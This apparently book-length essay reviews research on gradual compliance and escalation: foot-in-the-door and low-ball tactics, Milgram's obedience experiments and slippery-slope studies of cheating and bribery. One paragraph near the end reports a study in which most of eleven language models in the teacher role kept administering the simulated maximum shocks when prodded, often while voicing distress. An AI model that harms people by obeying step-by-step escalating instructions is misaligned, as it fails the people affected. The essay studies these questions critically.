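The freelancer's client happens to follow much of this advice. The freelancer carries out each errand, the errands take some effort, and weeks pass between them. The client departs from the advice mainly by paying her, though the pay gives her a separate reason to continue.

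### How large the effect is

The effects in the Palo Alto experiments were much larger than those in later studies. On the scale introduced earlier, the gap between the soap survey and the cold request corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, and the gap between the small driving sign and no first request to about 0.6. Meta-analyses of the later studies have generally found average correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. If about half of the people in a study comply, this means that 10 to 20 more people in every 100 agree to the larger request when a small one comes first. In one of these analyses, published in 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

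A small first request may be less effective when the larger one is demanding. In three successive experiments, psychologists tried to recruit blood donors by first asking for something smaller. They changed the procedure each time to make it more like the successful studies, but never found an effect on what people agreed to do or what they did.

An average correlation can also hide a mixture of strong and absent effects, as Burger's account predicts. Publication bias could well have inflated the average, because the meta-analyses relied largely on small studies that were not preregistered.

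*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports what appears to be the only recent direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's procedure, conducted in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the procedure increased compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Overall compliance also fell between the two dates. The researchers attribute the results to how closely the procedure resembles everyday life. This is plausible, since strangers who ask a few quick questions are now often salespeople or fraudsters, and people have learned to expect more requests.

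Door-in-the-face, a related technique, has held up better. The requester begins with something so large that most people refuse, then asks for the smaller thing he wanted. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes how researchers successfully repeated a 1975 experiment on this technique with 410 people in Cologne. So the weak results for foot-in-the-door do not simply reflect a general failure of old compliance experiments to work today.

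### When the terms change after agreement

The low-ball technique gets a person to agree to something and then makes the terms worse. Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, give the example of a car salesperson who agrees on a price with a customer, then claims to have discovered that the dealer would lose money and that the car costs $500 more. In a 1978 experiment, Robert Cialdini and colleagues phoned students and invited them to join a study. Some learned only after agreeing that it started at 7 a.m., and 53 percent of this group turned up, compared with 24 percent of those who knew the time before they answered.

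Isenberg and Brauer (2022) group low-balling with foot-in-the-door because both begin with an easy preparatory act. A requester using foot-in-the-door then asks for a second, larger favor, while one using low-balling asks for the same favor on worse terms, usually before the person has done anything beyond agreeing. The freelancer's client could low-ball her by asking for a file, waiting for her to agree, and only then mentioning that it is in a restricted folder.

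Burger and Caputo combined 19 published studies with 1,749 participants. They found that 53.7 percent complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6 percent of those told the full terms at the start, a correlation of 0.21. Their estimate may be somewhat high because they pooled the participants as if from one large experiment and left out unpublished work. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) covered 23 studies and 4,733 people and found a correlation of 0.16. Low-balling therefore seems about as effective as foot-in-the-door, or slightly more so.

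The low-ball effect also seems to depend more on the person asking. Burger and Caputo describe two experiments by Burger and Petty in which the effect shrank or disappeared when someone else presented the worse terms. A person who has said yes may feel she owes the favor to whoever asked, and may also worry about looking insincere. In two other experiments, requesters interrupted people before they could answer the first request, and these people agreed to the worse terms less often than those who had said yes aloud. Burger and Caputo think that commitment to the act, commitment to the person and concern about appearances probably all contribute, because the existing experiments cannot separate them.

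The size of the increase also matters. In a 1989 study by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev, 26.3 percent of people gave $2 to a cancer charity when asked for the full amount. Others first agreed to give a smaller sum and were then asked for the rest.

| First amount | Final amount | Gave the full $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $2.00 | 26.3% |
| $1.50 | $2.00 | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | $2.00 | 10.8% |

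Only the smallest increase got more people to agree than asking for the full price at once. Each of the three low-ball groups had about 37 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Burger and Caputo found a similar pattern in other studies. In the five studies where the price rose by at least half, low-balling did slightly worse than asking for the full price at once, though the difference was not significant. People may notice the trick, or they may find the new price excessive compared with the old one.

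### More than two steps

The donation study suggests that someone who wants to raise a price by a large amount should do it gradually, but Wang and colleagues did not test going from 50 cents to $2 through several small increases. Few researchers have tested longer sequences of increasing requests of any kind.

Researchers who have tested longer sequences of requests have usually added only one step. In 1981, Morton Goldman and colleagues compared the usual single preliminary request with two, the second larger than the first, and found that the extra request increased compliance with the final one. They called this "two feet in the door". French researchers later used the same idea with smokers, asking them first to answer some questions, then to go two hours without smoking, and finally to go a whole day. The extra step helped here too. Most of the smokers probably approved of what they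 were asked to do, so resistance to the request was not usually the obstacle.

These results do not show what would happen over ten steps. If each step made people a little more willing, the effects could add up, but each step also gives people another chance to refuse. Suppose 20 percent of people would agree to a large request made on its own. If a recruiter instead builds up to that request in ten steps, and 80 percent of those remaining agree at each one, only about 11 percent will agree to the last. If 90 percent agree at each step, about 35 percent will. The ten steps get more people to agree than the single request only if more than about 85 percent agree each time. A recruiter who can approach thousands of people and ignore those who drop out may accept a low rate, but then the steps may mainly identify people who were already willing rather than make people more willing.

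Milgram's obedience experiment, which had thirty shock levels, is the best-known laboratory example of step-by-step escalation, but the experimenter's authority makes it hard to compare with a polite request for a favor.

### Requests that people think are wrong

The researchers in these studies asked nearly everyone for something harmless, and often for something good, so the results may not apply to harmful requests. In their 1984 meta-analysis, Dillard and colleagues found that foot-in-the-door worked better for prosocial requests than for others. Self-perception could explain the difference. Someone who signs a petition and concludes that she supports good causes has no reason to help with a theft, and might be more inclined to refuse. But if she concludes instead that she helps when people ask, signing could make her easier to recruit.

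French researchers tested foot-in-the-door with requests for help with mildly illegal acts. In one experiment, a man stopped 74 pedestrians in Bordeaux and asked each of them to hold his stepladder while he unscrewed a road sign to take home. Before making that request, he asked roughly half of them to answer a few questions for an opinion poll. Of the people he asked only to hold the ladder, 47 percent agreed. Of those he had first asked about the poll, 39 percent agreed. That group includes two people who had refused the poll.

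This overall difference was not significant, but men's compliance rose from 37.5 to 70.6 percent after the poll, while women's fell from 55 to 14.3 percent. The researchers had not predicted this and proposed that society tolerates rule-breaking more in men. Reactance could explain the drop among women, because the same man made both requests without a pause, as in the condition that backfired for Chartrand and colleagues. But it would not explain the rise among men. Each subgroup had only about 20 people, so the pattern should be replicated before anyone tries to explain it.

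The other experiment took place in a bookshop, where a 12-year-old boy asked 160 adults to buy him a pornographic magazine. He asked half of them with no earlier request, and 6.3 percent agreed. He first asked the other half to take the magazine down from a high shelf. All of them did, and 21.3 percent then agreed to buy it. This is closer to gradual entrapment, since handing a child pornography is already questionable and buying it for him is worse. The researchers concluded that the technique worked only on men, whose compliance rose from four in 40 to 13 in 40. But women's compliance also rose, from one in 40 to four in 40, and the sample was too small to establish whether that was chance. Part of the effect may also be practical, because people who had already taken the magazine down had less left to do.

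There is similar evidence for low-balling. Burger and Caputo's meta-analysis includes two experiments that Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual published in 2014 on what they called deviant requests. Low-balling increased compliance from 38 to 80 percent in one experiment and from 27.5 to 45 percent in the other. These effects are large, and an independent replication would be useful.

The bookshop and low-ball results suggest that a preparatory step can sometimes make people more likely to agree to a request they regard as improper. The road-sign result shows that such a step can also fail, and that it may not be necessary, since almost half of the pedestrians who were asked without any preparation agreed to help a stranger take a road sign. None of the requests would have seriously hurt an identifiable person, and the researchers did not lead people through several increasingly serious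 wrongs over weeks, as the client does with the freelancer.

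## What the rising shock levels did in the obedience experiments

Most foot-in-the-door experiments involve only two requests, and hardly any ask people to hurt someone. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, had thirty steps, and participants had good reason to believe they were causing severe pain. In the best-known versions, most of them continued to the highest shock level. Psychologists often attribute this partly to the small steps, but Milgram did not design his experiments to measure their effect.

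### Thirty switches

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment that Milgram published. Forty men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory and learning. Each received $4.50 and was told he could keep it whatever happened after he arrived. He then drew lots with a supposed second volunteer, actually an accountant working for Milgram, to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real participant always got that role. An experimenter in a gray technician's coat strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

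The teacher sat in front of a shock generator with a row of thirty switches, from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. Labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The generator was a fake, but the teacher felt a real 45-volt sample shock before he began. He read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. Each time the learner got one wrong, the teacher had to announce the voltage, give the shock and move up a switch for the next mistake. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one.

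Before the main experiment began, each teacher gave seven shocks, up to 105 volts, in a practice run of ten words. He then started again at 15 volts with a new list. He had all thirty switches in front of him and knew the rule for moving up, unlike the freelancer, who had no idea that a request for a restricted file was coming. Perhaps the teacher assumed that the learner would master the list long before the last switch. The small steps may have made each shock easier to give, but they did not hide the later ones.

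In this version the learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on. If a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods, moving to the next only when the last had failed. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". Next he said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally that the teacher had no other choice. A teacher who still refused could leave without penalty.

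### Where the men stopped

Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65 percent, gave every shock up to 450 volts. Milgram had described the procedure to 14 Yale psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2 percent of people would do so. The gap might reflect gradual entrapment, because the students considered the whole sequence at once. But they were guessing about strangers, and their guesses don't show how many people would give 450 volts if they hadn't given smaller shocks first. Milgram suggested that the students were perhaps too remote from the situation to judge it.

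Nobody stopped before 300 volts. The 14 men who refused did so as follows.

| Last shock given | Men who stopped there | Share of those who had got that far |
|---|---|---|
| 300 volts | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| 315 volts | 4 of 35 | 11.4% |
| 330 volts | 2 of 31 | 6.5% |
| 345 volts | 1 of 29 | 3.4% |
| 360 volts | 1 of 28 | 3.6% |
| 375 volts | 1 of 27 | 3.7% |
| 390 to 435 volts | 0 of 26 | 0% |

The men became less likely to stop as the shocks got stronger. Gradual entrapment would produce this pattern, because each shock would make the next one harder to refuse. Sorting, which Heckman illustrated with urns, would also produce it if the men most inclined to refuse left at 300 and 315 volts and those who stayed were more willing from the start. The learner's silence might also explain it, because he never pounded again after 315 volts and the men heard nothing new that could have changed their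 minds.

The results make some other explanations less likely. Pay can't have mattered much, since Milgram got very similar results from 43 Yale undergraduates who took part without pay. Few of the men seem to have been indifferent. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered, 14 had fits of nervous laughter, and one had a seizure so violent that the experimenter halted the session. Afterward, the men rated how painful the last few shocks had been for the learner, giving an average of 13.4 on a 14-point scale.

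### Why the sequence might bind people

Milgram's 1963 paper lists 13 features of the situation that might account for the men's obedience or their distress, including Yale's reputation, the apparent value of the research and the lack of time to think. The small size of the steps is not on the list. Milgram (1974) gives a fuller account in *Obedience to Authority*, describing "binding factors" that hold a person in place, such as politeness, a wish to keep his promise of help and the awkwardness of walking out.

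Milgram counts the sequence of shocks among these factors. After the opening instructions, the experimenter only tells the teacher to keep going. The teacher has to justify to himself the shocks he has already given. Stopping would mean admitting that they were wrong, but if he continues he can still think of them as acceptable, so each shock adds to his reasons for giving the next. This self-justification implies that the pressure to continue grows. At the second switch, the teacher has one 15-volt shock to defend. At the twenty-first he has twenty, and the learner pounded on the wall after the last of them.

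In support, Milgram reports that many participants disparaged the learner afterward. One said the learner had been so stupid and stubborn that he deserved his shocks. People do say such things to justify what they have done. However, Milgram did not compare these men's opinions of the learner with those of people who had given no shocks, so the remarks show only that the justifications were available, not that they led anyone to continue giving shocks.

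Milgram's theory also contains a tension. His main explanation for obedience was the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for what he does. Milgram wrote that acts performed in this state have no bearing on a person's self-image. But a man who doesn't feel responsible for the first twenty shocks has no need to justify them by giving the twenty-first. The agentic state and the need to justify earlier shocks could apply to different men, or to the same man at different moments, but they are hard to combine.

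Some of the other binding factors have little to do with the gradual increase in voltage. Refusing meant breaking a promise and openly challenging the experimenter in his own laboratory. A person asked to give a 450-volt shock straight away would have felt some of that discomfort too.

The psychologist S. J. Gilbert offered an explanation in 1981 that does not depend on guilt. The first shock is harmless, and each one after it is only 15 volts stronger than the last. Someone who has given 210 volts and refuses to give 225 needs a reason why the second is wrong when the first was not, and the 15-volt difference isn't one. By the time the shocks are plainly dangerous, he has pressed every earlier switch without finding a natural place to stop. He would find it easier to stop if the kind of thing he was doing changed, and not just the amount.

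These arguments lead to different predictions. If the experimenter jumped from 60 volts to 300, Gilbert's argument implies that many people would refuse, because the jump would give them the break they need. Under Milgram's, they would still have their earlier shocks to defend, though these would be few and mild. If the steps stayed even but someone else had given the first twenty shocks, Milgram's argument implies more refusals at the twenty-first, while under Gilbert's the result would depend on whether the new teacher saw that shock as a start or a continuation.

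### Has anyone changed the steps?

Milgram varied many parts of his experiment, but he never isolated the effect of the gradual steps. A researcher could do so by randomly assigning people to the usual thirty steps, a handful of large ones, or an immediate request for 450 volts, with the same experimenter, learner and prods in each group. Haslam and Perry (2014), in *The Less Shocking Reality of Milgram's Experiments*, count 23 versions, most with only 20 or 40 participants. The share of people who went to the end ranged from 0 to 92.5 percent across versions, with an average of 43 percent. The highest figure comes from a version in which the participant only ran the word test while somebody else pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 people kept going to 450 volts.

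Most of these versions used the same rising series of shocks, so the steps cannot explain why obedience varied so much between them. The steps were not enough to bring most people to the highest shock level, since in many versions most people refused to go that far. The versions that kept the steps unchanged can't show whether they were necessary.

Milgram sometimes let teachers choose the voltage. Haslam and Perry combined data from 21 versions and 740 participants and found that the strongest influence was whether the experimenter directed the teacher to keep raising the shocks. Very few teachers went to the maximum when they could set the level themselves. They had the same row of switches, so taking a first small step was evidently not enough to make people keep raising the shocks. But a teacher who can choose can also stay at 15 volts without defying anybody, so the comparison is good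 evidence about the effect of instructions but not about the effect of step size.

Burger (2011), in *Alive and well after all these years*, guesses that few people, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch if the experimenter had told them to start there. He is probably right, but the lack of gradual steps would not be the only possible explanation for their refusal. A memory study that opens with its most dangerous shock looks absurd or sadistic, so participants would trust the experimenter much less than they did in Milgram's version. In the usual procedure, the rule of moving up one switch per mistake gives the strong shocks a kind of scientific rationale. To isolate the effect of the gradual steps, an experimenter would have to find a way to keep this rationale while asking people to start at 450 volts.

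The closest test of Gilbert's hypothesis comes from Poland. *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (Grzyb and Doliński, 2020) reports two studies of what people would do if the experimenter asked at once for a strong shock, such as 150 volts. Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Doliński had reason to favor the hypothesis, since their *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* describes the shock series as a "multiple foot-in-the-door" and calls that a highly effective technique. The results appear to have been negative, which would mean that the lower switches did little to prepare people for the higher ones.

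Even a firm negative result at 150 volts would leave most of the shock levels untested, because that is only the tenth of Milgram's thirty switches. Participants may also feel too little reluctance at that level for small steps to make much difference. In a Polish partial replication with ten switches, 90 percent of participants went to the highest one, according to the news site PsyPost.

Nobody seems to have varied the steps all the way to 450 volts while keeping everything else the same. The claim that small steps helped produce Milgram's 65 percent obedience rate is therefore an inference from where people stopped and from a loose analogy with foot-in-the-door research. In that research, small first requests usually have a modest effect on later compliance, and the effect can reverse when the same person immediately asks for more, as Milgram's experimenter did up to 29 times in under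 an hour.

### The demand at 150 volts

In Milgram's later versions, the learner grunted at 75 volts, complained at 120, demanded to be let out at 150 and was screaming by 285. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, pooled eight of the experiments to find out when people refused. In all eight, refusal was most likely at 150 volts. Experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at any other level. The learner's increasingly desperate expressions of pain were not associated with refusal.

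This fits Gilbert's argument well. The learner had gone along with the procedure until 150 volts, when he demanded to be released. Any further shock would then punish a man who wanted to leave, rather than continue an unpleasant test of a volunteer. The increase in voltage was the same as at every other step. In the 1963 version, where the learner made no sound at 150 volts, nobody stopped there. People refused only at 300 volts and after, once he had pounded on the wall and stopped answering. In both versions people tended to stop when the learner did something new.

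But the same finding limits how much the lack of a clear break between shock levels can explain. At 150 volts the learner demanded to be released, which gave people a very clear reason to stop, and most still went on. In the version that Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, treats as the basic one, 82.5 percent went past this demand, and 79 percent of those continued to 450 volts.

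Burger used the second figure to design a replication that would spare participants the worst of the distress. His 2009 study ended as soon as people had responded to the demand at 150 volts, and 70 percent were willing to go on. If 79 percent of those had continued to the end, as in Milgram's version, the final rate would have been an estimated 55 percent. Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008) quotes a warning from Alan Elms, who had assisted Milgram in 1961, that the absolute levels of obedience in a study ending at 150 volts and one ending at 450 are not directly comparable.

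The 79 percent figure does not establish that 150 volts was a point of no return. According to Burger, Packer thought that people had to decide there whether the learner's right to leave outweighed the experimenter's wish to continue, and that those who decided against the learner reinforced that decision each time they pressed another switch. But the figure could be about the same if the decision had no effect on what people did later. Suppose 65 of every 100 people would have gone to the end regardless of any decision at 150 volts, and about 17 of the others refused at or before that point. Then 65 of the remaining 83 or so would finish, which is just under 79 percent.

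Burger's 2011 article lists four features that made it hard for Milgram's participants to refuse. One is that the shocks rose in small increments. He thinks this worked partly through people's need to be consistent and partly through self-perception, as participants came to see themselves as the kind of person who follows the experimenter's instructions. The others are that responsibility was easy to pass to someone else, the situation was new to everyone, and people had hardly any time to think. Participants, acting as teachers, had to read the questions, listen to the answers, check them, announce the shock level and press the switch at a brisk pace, and the experimenter prompted them whenever they paused. Burger guesses that considerably fewer would have continued if they had been given a few minutes to decide when the learner first protested.

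The last of these features matters when applying Milgram's results to slower cases. The freelancer has weeks between errands, and nobody stands behind her chair. If haste accounted for much of the obedience at Yale, she should find it easier to stop than Milgram's teachers did, unless she uses the extra time to think of better excuses for continuing.

Burger and his colleagues found direct evidence on responsibility in what participants had said in the 2009 study. Among those who stopped early, 66.7 percent had made at least one remark suggesting that they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12.2 percent of those who followed instructions to the end. This is hard to reconcile with Milgram's argument about the sequence, because people who feel most responsible for their earlier shocks should have the most to justify, and so the strongest motive to continue. It also differs from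 Staw's experiment, where responsibility was associated with persisting. However, the study ended at 150 volts, when participants had only mild shocks to justify, and some may have spoken of their responsibility because they had already decided to stop.

### Did people obey, or believe in the experiment?

Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam who worked with Perry) and Stephen Reicher think people continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific cause. They call this engaged followership rather than obedience. If they are right, Milgram's teachers were less trapped by the gradual increase in shocks than willing to help with a project they thought worthwhile, however unpleasant. With Joanne Smith, they asked psychologists and students to rate how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 of Milgram's versions. Obedience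 was higher in versions where the ratings favored the experimenter.

The experimenter's prods seem to support them. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that in Burger's replication, the prods worked less well the more they resembled orders, and nobody who was told they had no choice went on. David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, found something similar in tapes of 140 of Milgram's original sessions. He reports in *Please continue* that the experimenter said "please continue" nearly three times as often as all the other prods combined, and that people almost always did. When the experimenter tried to argue, they tended to leave.

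Sorting complicates this evidence too, because the experimenter said "Please continue" to anyone who hesitated but used the fourth prod only on people who had just resisted the other three. The last prod would have looked useless even if it was as persuasive as the first. To compare them properly, an experimenter would have to choose at random which prod to use at the first sign of reluctance. The success of "Please continue" also fits Milgram's argument about the sequence, because with those words the experimenter requested nothing new and did not invite discussion of what had already happened.

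Other evidence counts more directly against engaged followership. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that Milgram's experimenter had recorded immediately after the sessions, 46 of them with people who had continued to the end. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they found little sign of devotion to science and much doubt that anyone had been seriously harmed. Participants may not have been candid with the man who had just told them to continue, but one might expect them to exaggerate their enthusiasm for his research, not hide it.

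In 2026 Kaposi and Sumeghy used 136 recordings to check whether the teachers completed every step that the memory test required for each shock (PsyPost, 2026). People who gave all the shocks broke the procedure in nearly half of these sequences, according to *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026). Some read out the next question while the learner was still protesting, which made the memory test pointless and brought the next shock closer. A person committed to the science would presumably have wanted the learner to hear the questions. But some of the violations may have been mistakes made under great stress, and people can believe in research without being good at carrying it out.

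### Did people believe in the shocks?

A more basic objection is that many participants may have seen through the deception. In Milgram's archive, Gina Perry found an unpublished analysis comparing how much participants believed the shocks were real with how strong a shock they gave. Those who doubted the shocks gave stronger ones on average, and PsyPost reports that those who believed the cover story tended to be more defiant.

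If that is right, the 65 percent who reached 450 volts in the best-known versions include some people who thought they were hurting nobody. We could learn little from their behavior about how anyone comes to do serious harm. The rising shock levels may even have helped them see through the cover story, since it is hard to believe that a respectable university would let a volunteer shock a silent man at 435 volts.

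Doubt may also result from continuing. Someone who has just given thirty shocks to a screaming man has good reason to decide that the screams were not real, and to say so when asked. That would be self-justification of the kind Milgram described. A measure of belief taken after the session therefore cannot show whether doubt led a person to continue or developed because he had. Milgram's 1963 figures suggest the opposite of Perry's, since the men in that version rated the last shocks as close to the maximum on his pain scale. But those ratings also came afterward, in an interview with someone the men might not have wanted to accuse of lying.

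### A conflict between two people

Milgram's critics have also argued about what sort of authority the experimenter had. He was in charge, but he was also supposed to be an expert who knew that the shocks caused no lasting damage. Trusting an expert's assurance is a milder failing than obeying an order to harm someone. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports a study in which students watched part of Milgram's film of the experiment and ranked six explanations for why a man kept giving shocks. They ranked expertise first and the right to give orders second, though the difference was not significant, and they ranked identification with the experimenter last. The students were outsiders judging one man about 30 years later, and none of the six explanations mentioned the gradual increase in shocks.

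Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, propose a simpler model. The teacher wants to avoid both hurting the learner and harming the experimenter, whose study he would spoil by leaving, but he cannot do both. This would explain why Haslam and Perry found less obedience when the learner was physically close or when the experimenter was out of the room, and no more obedience in a more prestigious setting.

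Small steps could matter in such a conflict even if people feel no need to justify what they have already done. Each switch is only 15 volts stronger than the last, but walking out is about equally embarrassing at every switch. A teacher who weighs only the next 15 volts against the embarrassment may find it easier to continue every time, although he would have walked out at once if he had weighed all 450 volts. This is speculation, but an experiment that varied the size of the steps could test it.

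### Language models in the teacher's role

Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran a version of the experiment with 11 open language models in the teacher's role, 12 buttons and up to five prods. Across 2,640 runs, most of the models reached or came close to the last button, often while producing expressions of distress. The researchers suspect this was partly because the models tend to continue patterns of text already in the conversation, so a long run of button presses makes another press more likely. That would be a kind of state dependence, but it would come from how these models generate text, and it gives no reason to think that people at a shock generator were doing the same. The models' training data also very probably included accounts of Milgram's experiment and how it ended. As in Milgram's work, none of the eight conditions began with the last button, so the study doesn't show how many models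 would have pressed it without first pressing the others.

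## How small wrongs change what seems acceptable

Many of Milgram's teachers sweated and trembled as they gave the last shocks, which suggests that they kept going even though they still thought it was wrong to hurt the learner. If the freelancer's standards change, her client will need to put much less pressure on her. She might not notice how far the requests have drifted, or wrongdoing might stop bothering her, or she might adopt beliefs that excuse it. Researchers have tested all three possibilities, but one of the best-known results has not held up and others conflict.

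### Overlooking a gradual change

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four studies of whether people accept others' cheating more readily when it grows slowly. In the first, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve an estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the truth. Half saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a sudden jump to about $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds.

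Approvers received 4 percent of each estimate they approved, or 56 cents for a $14 estimate. A computer checked one round in ten and charged them $5 if they had approved a bad estimate, so each bad approval cost them 50 cents on average. Signing a false statement therefore paid slightly better than refusing. Gino and Bazerman reported that people approved 52 percent of the inflated estimates after the slow rise and 24 percent after the jump. They also reported a gap when approvers earned nothing extra for approving (31 percent against 16) and when they earned a dollar for each correct judgment (19 percent against 3).

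These figures are no longer usable as evidence. A direct replication of one of the studies, in which Bazerman later took part, did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators describe the origins of their data, that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

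Some of Gino's other work is also in dispute. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) began a series on their blog, Data Colada, presenting evidence of fraud in four papers she had co-authored, which do not include the 2009 paper. According to *The Fraudulent Science of Success* (2025), an article in The Atlantic, a Harvard Business School investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in all four, and she has steadfastly denied any wrongdoing.

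Even if the results had held up, they might not have shown a change in moral standards. In one of the studies, people who had seen the slow rise later made higher estimates of their own, averaging $11.14 compared with $10.23 in the other group. Some of them may have lost track of what $10 in pennies looks like, in which case they could have signed the statement in good faith. The freelancer's requests are also easier to tell apart than two jars of pennies, because a press release, a colleague's schedule and a restricted file are different kinds of things. An expense claim that grows by a few dollars a month, by contrast, might well escape notice.

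### Small temptations before large ones

David Welsh and colleagues studied people's own cheating in *The Slippery Slope* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments. In three rounds, 73 students solved math problems, marked their own answers and paid themselves from an envelope of cash. Code numbers on the papers let the researchers secretly work out who had taken too much. The groups differed in how much they could take for each correct answer.

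| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt change | nothing | nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant pay | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Students in the gradual group cheated at about twice the rate of the others. The abrupt group resembles a cold request, because its members had no money to gain by cheating until the last round. The constant group, like the gradual group, had two earlier chances to cheat for money, but the stakes were high from the start. So earlier chances to cheat do not seem to be enough, and it may matter that the first ones are small. Welsh and colleagues think that people can easily excuse taking an extra quarter, and then use the same excuse for larger sums.

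The experiment had only about 24 students per group, so the doubling is a rough estimate. The experiment also differs from the freelancer's case, in which the client asks for a different and more harmful act each time. The students' reward for cheating rose over the rounds, but the act was always falsely claiming a correct answer, and it harmed no identifiable person.

Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), which also reports four experiments. In their game, each player acted as a chief executive bidding for contracts and could bribe the official who awarded them. Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* describes the two versions. In one, players could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in half of all later ties, and then offer an expenses-paid trip to Paris, which gave them an advantage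 in every tie. In the other, players could offer the trip immediately.

Severe bribery was more common when players could go straight to it. In the first experiment, 86 students played a five-round auction, according to Jacobs in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. The odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times as high in the abrupt version, according to the paper as quoted by the website Broadly. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. For example, if 20 percent of players offered the trip after the banquet, about 55 percent would have offered it when it came first.

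One possible reason is that a player who had already paid for a banquet had less to gain from the trip, although Köbis and colleagues report that the size of the payoffs did not account for the difference. Another is that players in the gradual version had two chances to think about whether they wanted to be corrupt. Köbis's own explanation, quoted by PsyPost, is that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly, especially in rapid succession, and would rather get the benefits from a single act. If he is right, the freelancer might be more willing to continue than a player who faces the next bribe within minutes, because weeks pass between her errands, but the experiments did not test this.

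The two sets of results might both be correct. An extra quarter hardly looks like theft, but the banquet was plainly a bribe, so a player who took the first step already had to see himself as someone who bribes officials. Small steps might lead people into wrongdoing only when the early ones do not look wrong. That would apply to the freelancer, whose first errand was harmless. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and the two experiments also differed in the type of wrongdoing, the rewards and whether another person was present.

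One or both results may also be wrong. Neither appears to have had a large preregistered replication. Köbis and colleagues did make their data and materials public, according to the Association for Psychological Science, which makes errors easier to find. A statistical review of 99 articles from the wider field of dishonesty research estimated that few of the findings would replicate and that many studies had gone unpublished.

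Another experiment is closer to the freelancer's case because the harm increased over time. Players in a repeated game generally avoided a lie that would seriously harm their partner. But when a harmless lie gradually became harmful, they tended to keep lying to the end. They may have grown more tolerant of the harm, or they may have been lying out of habit and stopped thinking about how much the lie now harmed their partner.

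### Getting used to lying

People who notice they are doing wrong may still feel less bad about it each time. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot gives the example of cheating on taxes. The first time, people feel bad, which limits how much they lie. By the next time they have adapted, so less holds them back.

Sharot, Neil Garrett and colleagues at University College London tested this idea in 2016 with 55 people and more jars of pennies, holding between £15 and £35. Each participant saw a clear picture of a jar and advised a partner, secretly an actor, on how much it held. The partner supposedly believed that an accurate estimate would earn them both the most. The researchers changed the actual rules from one block of 60 rounds to the next, so that exaggerating could benefit the participant at the partner's expense, benefit both, or benefit the partner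 at the participant's expense. In another block, honest advice was best for both, and the researchers used this block to estimate what each participant really thought was in the jars. This let them measure lies without asking anyone to admit to them.

Participants exaggerated by about £7 on average when it helped them and hurt the partner, and by about £13 when it helped both. In both cases the lies grew over the block. When exaggerating cost them money, they hardly lied. A follow-up with 25 people included lies that helped only the partner and cost the participant nothing. These started at about the same level as selfish lies but did not clearly grow.

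Twenty-five of the original participants played in a brain scanner while the researchers measured activity in regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. A selfish lie of a given size produced a weaker response there late in the block than early in it. The more the response shrank from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. The researchers suggest that people lied more because their emotional reaction was fading.

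The evidence that lying grew is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The scanner did not measure guilt, the amygdala responds to many other things, and the sample was small. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that researchers needed to replicate the brain results with more people and look at other brain regions.

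The experiment also had no equivalent of a cold request, because every participant had the chance to lie in the early rounds before reaching the late ones. People may have lied more over time only because they became confident that nobody would challenge them. The follow-up partly answers this objection, since lies that benefited the partner were just as safe and did not clearly grow. But people have less reason to use that safety when someone else gets the money.

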